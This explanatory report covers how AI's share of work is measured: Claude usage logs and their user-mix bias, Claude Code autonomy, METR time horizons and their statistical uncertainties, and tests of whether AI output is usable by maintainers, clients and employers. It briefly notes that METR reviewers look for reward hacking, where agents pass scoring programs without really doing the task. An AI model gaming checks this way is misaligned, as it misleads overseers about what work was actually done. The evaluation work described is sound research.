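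Tasks rated as feasible account for 97% of the Claude use in the study, so people rarely use Claude for work rated as infeasible. Higher observed exposure also goes with slightly weaker official job forecasts. For every additional 10 percentage points of coverage, projected employment growth through 2034 is 0.6 percentage points lower. The 2023 ratings alone show no such relationship.

The half weight for augmentation is a judgement about how much collaborative use should matter for jobs, and it means the score combines assistance and delegation. An occupation in which people delegate a fifth of the work to Claude gets the same score as one in which they collaborate with it on two-fifths.

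In April 2026, Anthropic launched a survey that asked Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, and it linked the answers of about 9,700 respondents to their usage. Their estimates were systematically higher than the observed exposure of their occupations, which is based on usage logs. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. People who used Claude in more automated ways gave higher estimates. They may know more about what it can finish alone, or they may have delegated more because they already believed in it. Workers who don't use Claude might well give lower estimates.

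### Whose work the logs contain

Yin and Ogut argue that logs mix two things together: how useful AI is for an occupation, and how many people from that occupation use the platform. They write the measured exposure of occupation *o* on platform *p* as

measured exposure = ψ × true exposure + task selection + random noise

where ψ is the occupation's share of the platform's conversations divided by its share of employment. If a platform's users matched the workforce, ψ would be 1 for every occupation. Computer and mathematical occupations produce 32% of consumer Claude conversations but hold 3.4% of US jobs, so their ψ is about 9. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs and produce 0.7% of conversations, so theirs is about 0.08. Collecting more conversations from the same users would not correct this.

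Yin and Ogut tested how much the choice of platform matters when estimating how employment changed after 2022 in more exposed occupations. They used survey data covering 13.1 million person-years between 2015 and 2024 and ran the same analysis with ten exposure measures built from different Claude and Microsoft Copilot data. All ten estimates were negative, but the largest was 1.9 times the smallest. The date of the data alone made almost as much difference. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered employment by 0.12 percentage points with the earliest Claude.ai data and by 0.22 points with the latest.

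Yin and Ogut also built the composite measure separately from Claude's consumer and enterprise logs. The consumer version gave a negative and statistically significant estimate every time, while the enterprise version gave a positive estimate that was indistinguishable from zero. They attribute the difference to the users, because the two channels share the same models, classifier and task ratings. Differences between users probably explain much of it, but the records also differ, because each consumer record is a whole conversation and each enterprise record is a single prompt and response.

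They then corrected for the mix of users by dividing each occupation's exposure by ψ. The employment estimate shrank by 93% for the Anthropic composite, which left it indistinguishable from zero, and by 42% for Copilot, whose users resemble the workforce more closely. The relationship between observed exposure and official job forecasts shrank by nearly half.

The corrected estimates are not the true values either. If a measure consists only of conversation shares, dividing it by ψ leaves only the size of the occupation. In the corrected ranking of the composite, large occupations such as customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers rank highest, while statistical assistants fall 340 places. Yin and Ogut treat the original and corrected estimates as the two ends of a plausible range. Even this requires assuming that the choice of tasks within an occupation biases the result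 in the same direction as the mix of occupations, which no current data can test.

Logs seem to capture augmentation among a platform's users better than they capture substitution in the workforce, since a worker whose employer has automated a task no longer opens a chat window to do it.

### How long agents work, and when people step in

Agent logs are more detailed because they record what the agent does and when the user steps in. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's longest turns had nearly doubled in length, from under 25 minutes to over 45. That increase applies to only about one turn in a thousand, and almost every percentile below the 99th stayed fairly stable. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people returned to work from the holidays.

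Claude Code asks permission before each action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to new users checking each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

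At a rate of 9% per turn, a session of ten turns would have a 61% chance of at least one interruption if each turn carried the same independent risk. This figure still leaves out many interventions, because a user who waits for the agent to finish and then types a correction has not interrupted it.

Users interrupted Claude for several reasons, not only to fix mistakes. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Claude also stopped on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The most complex tasks therefore involved a good deal of human steering, some of it at Claude's request.

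Agents seem to need less help than they did. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. In Anthropic's later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, the share of sessions spent debugging fell by nearly half over seven months. Better agents could explain both changes, but the share spent debugging may also have fallen because people used Claude Code more for other things, such as data analysis and documents.

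On the public API, Anthropic looked at single actions by agents, such as running a program or sending a message. It found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude sometimes detected a human who was not there, which makes these figures too high. But Anthropic cannot see what customers do with the output, so it may miss people who review an agent's work later, which would make them too low.

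### Estimating time saved from transcripts

A researcher could use a transcript of what a person and an AI produced together to estimate how long the person would have taken alone. METR's *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents* (2026) applied this idea to 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. METR did this partly to find a cheaper alternative to experiments, which become more expensive as people grow less willing to work without AI.

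METR first used GPT-4o to summarise what the agent did while keeping the changes to the code. It then used GPT-5 to estimate how long an experienced software engineer would need to produce the successful part of the output, leaving out failed attempts, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents. Finally, METR divided this estimate by the time the person had spent, which it measured by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. The resulting time savings factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

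METR calls these figures a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive the staff became, for several reasons:

- People do things with AI that they would not otherwise have done. Of eight pieces of work that one staff member reviewed, 3.5 fell into this category, and they made up about 47% of the estimated time. A tool that would have taken ten hours to write does not save ten hours if nobody would have written it.
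- GPT-5 tended to overestimate. METR compared it with 34 human estimates, and in most cases the model gave the longer time. The staff were also specialists in their own work, so they would often have been faster than the generic engineer whom GPT-5 had in mind.
- The transcripts leave out work without Claude Code. If a researcher codes for four hours at four times the usual speed and spends four hours in meetings, the day's output is 2.5 times as large.

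The measure of time spent may add another upward bias. Suppose someone types a request at 10:00, reads the resulting code until 10:30 and then types a correction. Only the ten-minute windows that start at 10:00 and 10:30 count, so the measure misses twenty minutes of reading. A quick message has the opposite effect because it counts as ten minutes, but checking can take a long time without any typing.

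The person with the highest factor ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one at a time. Working in parallel may make people faster in a way that experiments with one task at a time would miss. It may also only lead to more low-value work, and seven people are too few to tell.

Epoch AI, a research group, gives a similar warning about its own estimate of coding uplift, which also relies on language models to judge how long the work would have taken without AI. Without it, engineers would have built less or something different, so the time needed to reproduce their exact output is more than the time AI saved them.

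### Checking and repair outside the log

A directive conversation, in which the user asks once and Claude produces a result, counts as autonomous completion only if the result is usable. In the November 2025 API sample, 64% of records were directive and Claude judged 49% successful. The share that were both was therefore between 13% and 49%, depending on how much the two groups overlapped. On Claude.ai, 32% of conversations were directive, so the share was at most 32%.

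Some of these apparent successes still needed human work. A user may copy the answer into a document, correct two figures and rewrite the opening, and Anthropic would have no record of these changes. Checking takes time even when there is nothing to fix. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Reading it all would use up much of the time saved, and if employees read only some of it, the logs would not show which results they had checked.

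The opposite mistake is also possible, since the developer's conversation in the double-charging example would count as augmentation even if an agent could have fixed the bug alone. Logs usually don't include the user's reasons for staying involved or any later repairs. If one company has an editor correct every translation its software requests from Claude, and another publishes its translations unread, their API records could be identical.

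## Benchmarks that measure the length of tasks AI completes alone

Usage logs mix an AI's work with its user's, so researchers who want to know what the AI can do alone have to test it without a user. Benchmarks do this, but a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the tasks were. For its time horizon metric, METR therefore measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people need to complete it.

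METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the method, measured length because agents often had the skills and knowledge for each step but struggled to string many steps together. The time a human expert took on a task also strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Version 1.1 of METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest up to 30 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result as a pass or fail. METR wants every task to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Debugging a complex system can be a single long task, because each fix may reveal a problem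 that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts would understand.

For its human baselines, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian put the typical number of attempts at about four per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, the square root of 1 × 4. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead.

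METR then connects the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages the exchange between them. Staff adjust this set-up on a small, separate group of tasks. They then launch six independent runs of each test task. In each run, the agent works alone until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text it can process. Afterwards, human reviewers look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets past the scoring program without doing the task as intended, and judge some recorded successes to be illegitimate.

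The last step is to fit a curve to the results. METR assumes that an agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and the chance of success is one half. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by e^−β. For each agent, METR finds the *h* and β that best match the observed passes and failures. METR gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that twenty variations on one problem don't dominate the result.

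### A worked example

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours and 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes. These two figures determine the logistic curve relating success rate to task length. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the curve's slope is β = ln(4) / log₂(719/70) ≈ 0.41. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third.

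| Time a person needs | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 19 seconds | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

The success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. An agent with a 12-hour horizon fails about a third of four-hour tasks, and it has a fair chance at tasks that take a person a full 40-hour working week. The estimate for 40-hour tasks is an extrapolation, because no task in the suite is that long.

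A 99% horizon would be even less certain, and METR does not report one for any model. To measure it accurately, METR would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. The result would also depend heavily on the choice of method and on faulty tasks. If the scoring program is broken on one task in a hundred, even a perfect agent will score only 99%. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend.

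In METR's data, Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. A steep logistic curve implies near-certain success on such tasks, so a few failures make the fitted curve shallower. When METR changed all those failures to successes, the curve became steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and almost doubled the 80% horizon to over two hours. By the same calculation as before, the 99% horizon would rise from 19 seconds to about four minutes. So the 19-second figure doesn't show that Opus 4.6 becomes unreliable on tasks that take people longer than that.

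### What the agent does alone and what people supply

Each pass is strictly autonomous, because nobody intervenes between the instruction and the result. The agent has to plan, choose its tools, notice its own errors and decide when it has finished. The 19-hour horizon that Anthropic calculated differs mainly because it came from conversations, in which users could split up the work and correct it.

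People still do a lot of work before and after the run. In the example of the online shop that charges some customers twice, somebody has to notice the double charges and describe them clearly. To turn the bug into a benchmark task, an evaluator would also have to set up a working copy of the shop's software and write tests that distinguish a correct fix from a wrong one. None of this work counts towards the two hours a developer needs for the fix.

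The scoring program checks every fix, which a developer would have to do in practice, and nobody has to repair the failures. Work that passes the program's tests may also not be good enough for a person to accept. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole.

METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, because the people it pays have never seen the task before. Someone who already knows the project would usually be faster, so a 12-hour horizon corresponds to fewer than 12 hours of that person's work. How many fewer depends on how much of the 12 hours went on getting to know the material.

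A horizon measured on software tasks does not apply to other work. METR found similar exponential growth in several other domains, but with horizons at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In some domains, the measure may not work. Nguyen and Fithian point to a METR study of video understanding, in which the time a task takes people correlated little with whether AI succeeded, and to a similar finding in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* for a broad range of job tasks. If an AI is as likely to fail a ten-minute task as a ten-hour one, fitting a curve will still produce a horizon, but the number will mean very little.

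### How the horizon has grown

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon was about five minutes for the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, and close to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two years later.

The tasks soon began to become too easy for new models. In January 2026 METR released version 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It also corrected tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old uncertainty ranges, but some changed a lot.

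| Model | Horizon on the original suite | Horizon on version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The estimates shifted mainly because the tasks changed and results varied randomly between runs. METR also moved to different software for running the tests, but this made little difference. Estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so growth looked faster. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days on the original suite to 131 days on version 1.1. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 to 89 days. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two suites measure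 slightly different trends.

The larger suite narrowed the uncertainty ranges, but they are still wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% range on version 1.1 is just under three hours to just over twelve.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. This is because METR needs tasks that an agent fails to find the task length at which it fails half the time, and by then few were left.

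METR could not set an upper limit for the next model, Claude Mythos 5. In June METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks as a quick way to find a limit, but the model solved some that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved. METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a limit. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, partly because of extra information from Anthropic.

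### Uncertain levels and steadier growth

The suite's most obvious weakness is in its longest tasks. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more. The other 26 have estimated times, and METR calculates that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. Even a single timed attempt is within a factor of three in only 80% of cases, although averaging several attempts helps.

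Errors of this size can make an agent's horizon look longer than it is. Suppose METR has twenty tasks that would really take a person eight hours. It will overestimate some at sixteen hours or more and underestimate others at four or less. The tasks that appear longest will therefore include many overestimates, and an agent that solves them will get too long a horizon. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The results suggest that correcting for the noise could lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25 to 40%. METR stresses that this estimate is very uncertain, because the same amount of added noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. A cruder check, in which METR capped every task at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

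Another bias works in the opposite direction, because METR averages only successful human attempts, and people who gave up or ran out of time would presumably have needed longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for these failures raised horizons by 28 to 47%. If the human times were off by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

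Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons themselves because many errors affect all models alike. If METR's professionals took twice as long as they should have on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the growth rate from one model to the next would be the same. Errors that vary with task length could distort the trend. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR assigns stronger people to harder tasks, which would make the hardest tasks look shorter than they are and lead METR to underestimate growth.

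At a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 2.3 in the uncertainty about levels corresponds to about five months of progress. That matters when judging whether an agent can do a particular two-day job. It matters less when forecasting whether agents will handle month-long software projects in one year or in five, provided that the trend continues.

METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any choice of statistical method, and a few tasks had a large effect on its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The model's horizon was about 12 hours on the full suite, but fell by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes, when METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are publicly available. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks in which the agent has to optimise something. Claude Opus 4.5 had failed at least some of its runs on four of the five. Opus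 4.6 passed every run on three of those four and 86% of runs on the other. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores seemed legitimate. If so, the 12-hour figure reflects a real strength in optimisation that users might not see in other kinds of work.

#### Is a longer task a harder one?

Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They used item-response theory, a set of techniques from educational testing that examiners use to estimate how hard each question is from which students get it right, and how able each student is from which questions they get right. They treated 26 AIs as the students and the 228 tasks as the questions, and related difficulty to human time with a flexible curve called a spline.

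Difficulty barely changed with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, and stayed close to METR's straight line elsewhere. An AI could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a modest improvement, but needed a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as tenfold increases. The new curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did, and most of the gain came from GPT-4-era models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The two curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the new one changes estimates of early horizons more than recent ones.

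The reanalysis also partly supports METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's model gives every AI an ability score without converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the model's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability at software tasks, even where the minutes on its axis are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian warn that a straight line is not guaranteed beyond the present range, so a suite with much longer tasks could have flat or steep stretches of its own.

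Other work suggests that the exact form of the curve matters less for comparing models than for interpreting a single horizon. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems, then tried a formula in which the chance of success decays exponentially with the time a human needs. The two formulas ranked the models in much the same order and gave horizons of comparable size. The paper describes the horizons as "benchmark-specific" summaries that depend on the human baseline and the kind of task, which seems the right way to read METR's horizons too.

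#### What repeated runs reveal

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which reanalyses METR's data, argues that a horizon curve alone cannot show how an agent's hourly risk of a fatal mistake changes during a task.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of one-hour tasks and 58% of two-hour tasks. If every task carried the same constant risk of failure per hour, success at two hours would be 70% of 70%, or 49%. The higher figure could mean that agents make fewer mistakes after the first hour. But the results would be the same if half of all tasks carried no risk and the other half carried a constant 60% risk per hour. Under the first explanation, an agent that has worked for a day without failing has become safer to leave alone, while under the second it was probably just working on an easy task.

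Repeated runs help to separate the two accounts. If tasks differ in how hard they are for an agent, it should pass some of them every time and fail others nearly every time. This pattern is common in METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the runs were independent and success depended only on task length, about 60% of the sets of runs by one AI on one task would be all passes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. Inferring the risk within a task from such patterns still requires assumptions. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* assumes, for instance, that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones.

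The high share of unanimous results also means that rerunning an agent after a failure will often not help, so a person will have to step in.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

On 20 November 2026 METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents its evidence on how far public models could speed up AI research and development. The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

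One plausible reason for the gap is how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Tasks that a program can check are the easiest to train on and also the easiest to put in a time-horizon suite. If this explanation is right, horizons on such tasks will tend to overstate what models can do in work that is hard to check.

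METR tested judgment in at least two ways. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The evaluation-design task is close to METR's own job, so its staff are well placed to judge the results. It also resembles a part of AI research that a company would have to automate before AI could run the whole process. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can meet METR's bar and still not be worth using. The improvement is still a reason not to treat the weakness as permanent.

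Earlier tests had shown similar weaknesses. When METR gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task in June, the model made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. It also sometimes misread nuanced instructions in difficult software tasks. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research and development on frontier projects lasting several weeks, even though METR's software tasks had not reached the limit of the model's abilities.

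By September METR had changed the mix of tests. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) spent ten business days testing it on five tasks. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another used a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had rated. An agent working on the speedrun can try a change, see whether training got faster and try again, but an agent judging an argument gets no such feedback.

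Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and critic of some claims about rapid AI progress, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them. OpenAI reported a similar gap that week between METR's original tasks and work its own employees assigned, though people disagree about how to interpret it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to stay hard to establish. Without an automatic check, experts have to score each attempt, which limits how many attempts METR can test and makes the results depend on what those experts value. A time horizon for such work would also need human baselines, and it is unclear how long a skilled person should take to think of a good research idea.

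## Tests of whether AI's unaided work is good enough to use

An automatic check covers only what somebody wrote a test for. People who use the work also care whether it is readable, documented and consistent with the work it joins. In August 2025, METR scored the same AI-written code with automatic tests and on these broader criteria, and the two scores differed sharply.

### Code that works but needs repair

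METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a test of an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues, which are requests for a fix or a new feature, from two large open-source projects. The issues came from METR's own trial of experienced developers, whose solutions had taken between 20 minutes and four hours, and 1.3 hours on average. The agent worked alone and submitted each solution as a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. METR first ran tests that the agent had not seen, which the developers had written for their own solutions. Its staff then read one solution for each of 15 issues and judged whether the project could merge it into its main code without substantial extra work.

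The agent passed the tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points), which fits reasonably well with the model's time horizon of about an hour. Of the 15 solutions METR's staff read, four had passed the tests and none was ready to merge.

| Problem | Solutions that failed the tests (11) | Solutions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts lack adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
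| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other weaknesses, such as long-winded or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

In one working solution, the agent wrote a function that cuts a section out of a text without splitting an emoji in half. It did the same job as the human version, for which the developer had written 26 tests. But the agent wrote new code to count the characters when the project already had a function for that, and it did not supply adequate tests or documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

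Across all 15 solutions, the estimated repair time averaged 42 minutes. For the four that passed the tests, it averaged 26 minutes, about a third of the time developers had spent on an average issue from scratch. The agent had done a good part of the work on those four, but a person still had to finish it. By the definitions used here, the agent therefore counts as assisting with all 15 tasks but completing none. Passing the tests was an unreliable guide to how much repair remained. In METR's published examples, one solution with a faulty core function needed about 20 minutes of repair, while one whose core function worked needed 30. These repair times are rough estimates that METR's staff made by comparing each solution with the human one.

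The model METR tested is now far behind the best, and the sample was small. Even if one solution in six had been ready to merge, METR would have had about a 6% chance of finding none among 15. The two projects were large and mature, with stricter documentation and formatting rules than most code has to meet, and METR used fairly simple software to run the agent. On the other hand, METR chose issues whose human solutions came with many tests, and such issues may be more clearly defined than most.

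### What maintainers would merge

METR's staff had no say over what the two projects accepted, so for its next study METR recruited people who had a say in their own projects. The study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects that scores solutions with automatic tests. Four active maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Most of these pull requests had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged, and METR did not tell them which solutions came from people.

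The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score and rescaled the models' results. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's solutions, its adjusted score is 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests (about 35 points lower without it), and the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

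The maintainers would have accepted 68% of the human solutions, even though all of them had already met a project's standard once. They rated the human solutions as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, so many of the rejections were probably about final details that are a matter of taste. In any test of this kind, an acceptance rate for AI is therefore hard to interpret unless the same reviewers also judge human work.

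Even after the adjustment, the comparison is not entirely fair. The human solutions had usually gone through rounds of comments and changes before a project merged them, while each model had a single attempt, so human first drafts would presumably have scored below 68%. The models benefited, however, from METR telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, one of the most common faults in the 2025 study.

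Some rejected solutions had passed the tests but did not fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4's solutions were accepted only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures were due only to code quality, whereas the older model had failed the tests. An acceptance rate would barely show this improvement, though the change probably left less to repair for whoever took over the code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality.

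Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write tests to confirm one change, so the tests may reject a different but equally good solution. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. The maintainers looked at 31 failed solutions to 27 issues and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one issue.

METR found weaker evidence that the tests also exaggerate how fast the models are improving. The models' test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than their adjusted acceptance rate, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, well within the range of chance, when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. METR also thinks that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The study shows that the test score overstated how much usable code these agents produced in one attempt,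 but not how much they could have produced with better instructions.

### Paid freelance projects

Code is unusual in having maintainers with written standards. For most other work, the closest equivalent is a client who decides whether to accept the work. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 freelance projects, from 23 fields, that professionals had already completed for pay. An agent attempts each project in full, and people compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if its work would be at least as acceptable to a paying client.

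In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, which is six out of 240. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and helped to create the index, valued the successful work at $1,720. Scale AI also examined hundreds of failed deliveries:

- In 45.6%, the work was below the professional standard that a client would accept.
- In 35.7%, it was incomplete or malformed. Agents delivered videos that stopped early, left out source files or handed in empty folders.
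- In 17.6%, there were technical faults.

Thirteen months later the best result was more than 16 times as high. In its November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for the model, or roughly 100 projects, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Part of the rise may have come from delivering fewer unfinished or faulty files, which accounted for just over half of the failures in 2025 if no delivery had both problems. But a complete, working file still fails if the work in it is poor, so the models must have improved at the work itself or have already been better at it than their broken deliveries suggested.

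As with the double-charging bug, somebody would still have to check every delivery from a model that scores 41.3%, so the score doesn't mean a client could leave that share of projects to the model. Seeing that a folder is empty takes a moment, but finding a mistake in a building plan may take hours.

Freelance projects also differ from work inside a company because the client has to explain the job to an outsider, so much of the necessary information is already in writing. Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, ran a similar test on 322 jobs that human freelancers had completed to the client's satisfaction. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* describes these jobs as the kind most favourable to automation. Success on them may be weak evidence that AI can do a task whose requirements colleagues know but mostly haven't written down.

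### Preferred to an expert's version

OpenAI's GDPval also compares AI with professionals, but it measures whose work graders prefer. Experts from many industries wrote tasks based on their own work, other experts completed them, and AI models attempted the same tasks alone. The management scholar Ethan Mollick writes in *Real AI Agents and Real Work* (One Useful Thing) that a third group of experts then graded the results without knowing which came from AI. Grading took about an hour per question.

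In the results that Mollick describes, the human experts narrowly beat the AI models, though the margin varied widely by industry. Newer models did much better than older ones, and he expected the next generation to beat the experts on average. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra when it released the model in autumn 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026), so the model's score of about 21% on the Remote Labor Index cannot be compared directly with a GDPval score.

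A grader who prefers the AI's version has not necessarily found it usable. Both versions may contain a mistake that somebody would have to fix, and the AI's may simply be the better of two flawed drafts. The opposite also happens, when both versions are good enough and the expert's is slightly more elegant. Suppose that graders compare 100 pairs of financial reports and then say whether the AI's version could go to a client as it is:

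| | AI version usable as it is | AI version needs repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader prefers the AI version | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Grader prefers the expert's version | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The AI ties with the experts on preference, scoring 50%, but 45 of its 100 reports need repair. If the experts improved and won every comparison, the AI's score would fall to zero even though the same 55 reports would still be usable. A preference score depends on the quality of the competing work, and someone deciding whether to send a report usually has no second version to compare it with.

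Preference rates also give every win the same weight. Mollick notes that AI lost mainly because it formatted results badly or did not follow instructions exactly, and less often because it made things up or got facts wrong. A person can often fix a badly formatted table in minutes. A well-presented report with one wrong total could do more damage if a client relied on it, yet it might win its comparison if the grader missed the error. A preference rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so it is weak evidence of how much human work remains.

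### Work to an employer's standard

Epoch AI used a stricter standard, the one it expects its own staff to meet. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks drawn from Epoch's work, and people graded the results by hand. No model met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

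Epoch published an earlier round in October, with some older models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe its design in *The Epoch Brief*. The models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and received about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

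The graders used a list of requirements that they would also apply to an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements, so a 65% score doesn't mean that AI saved 65% of the working time.

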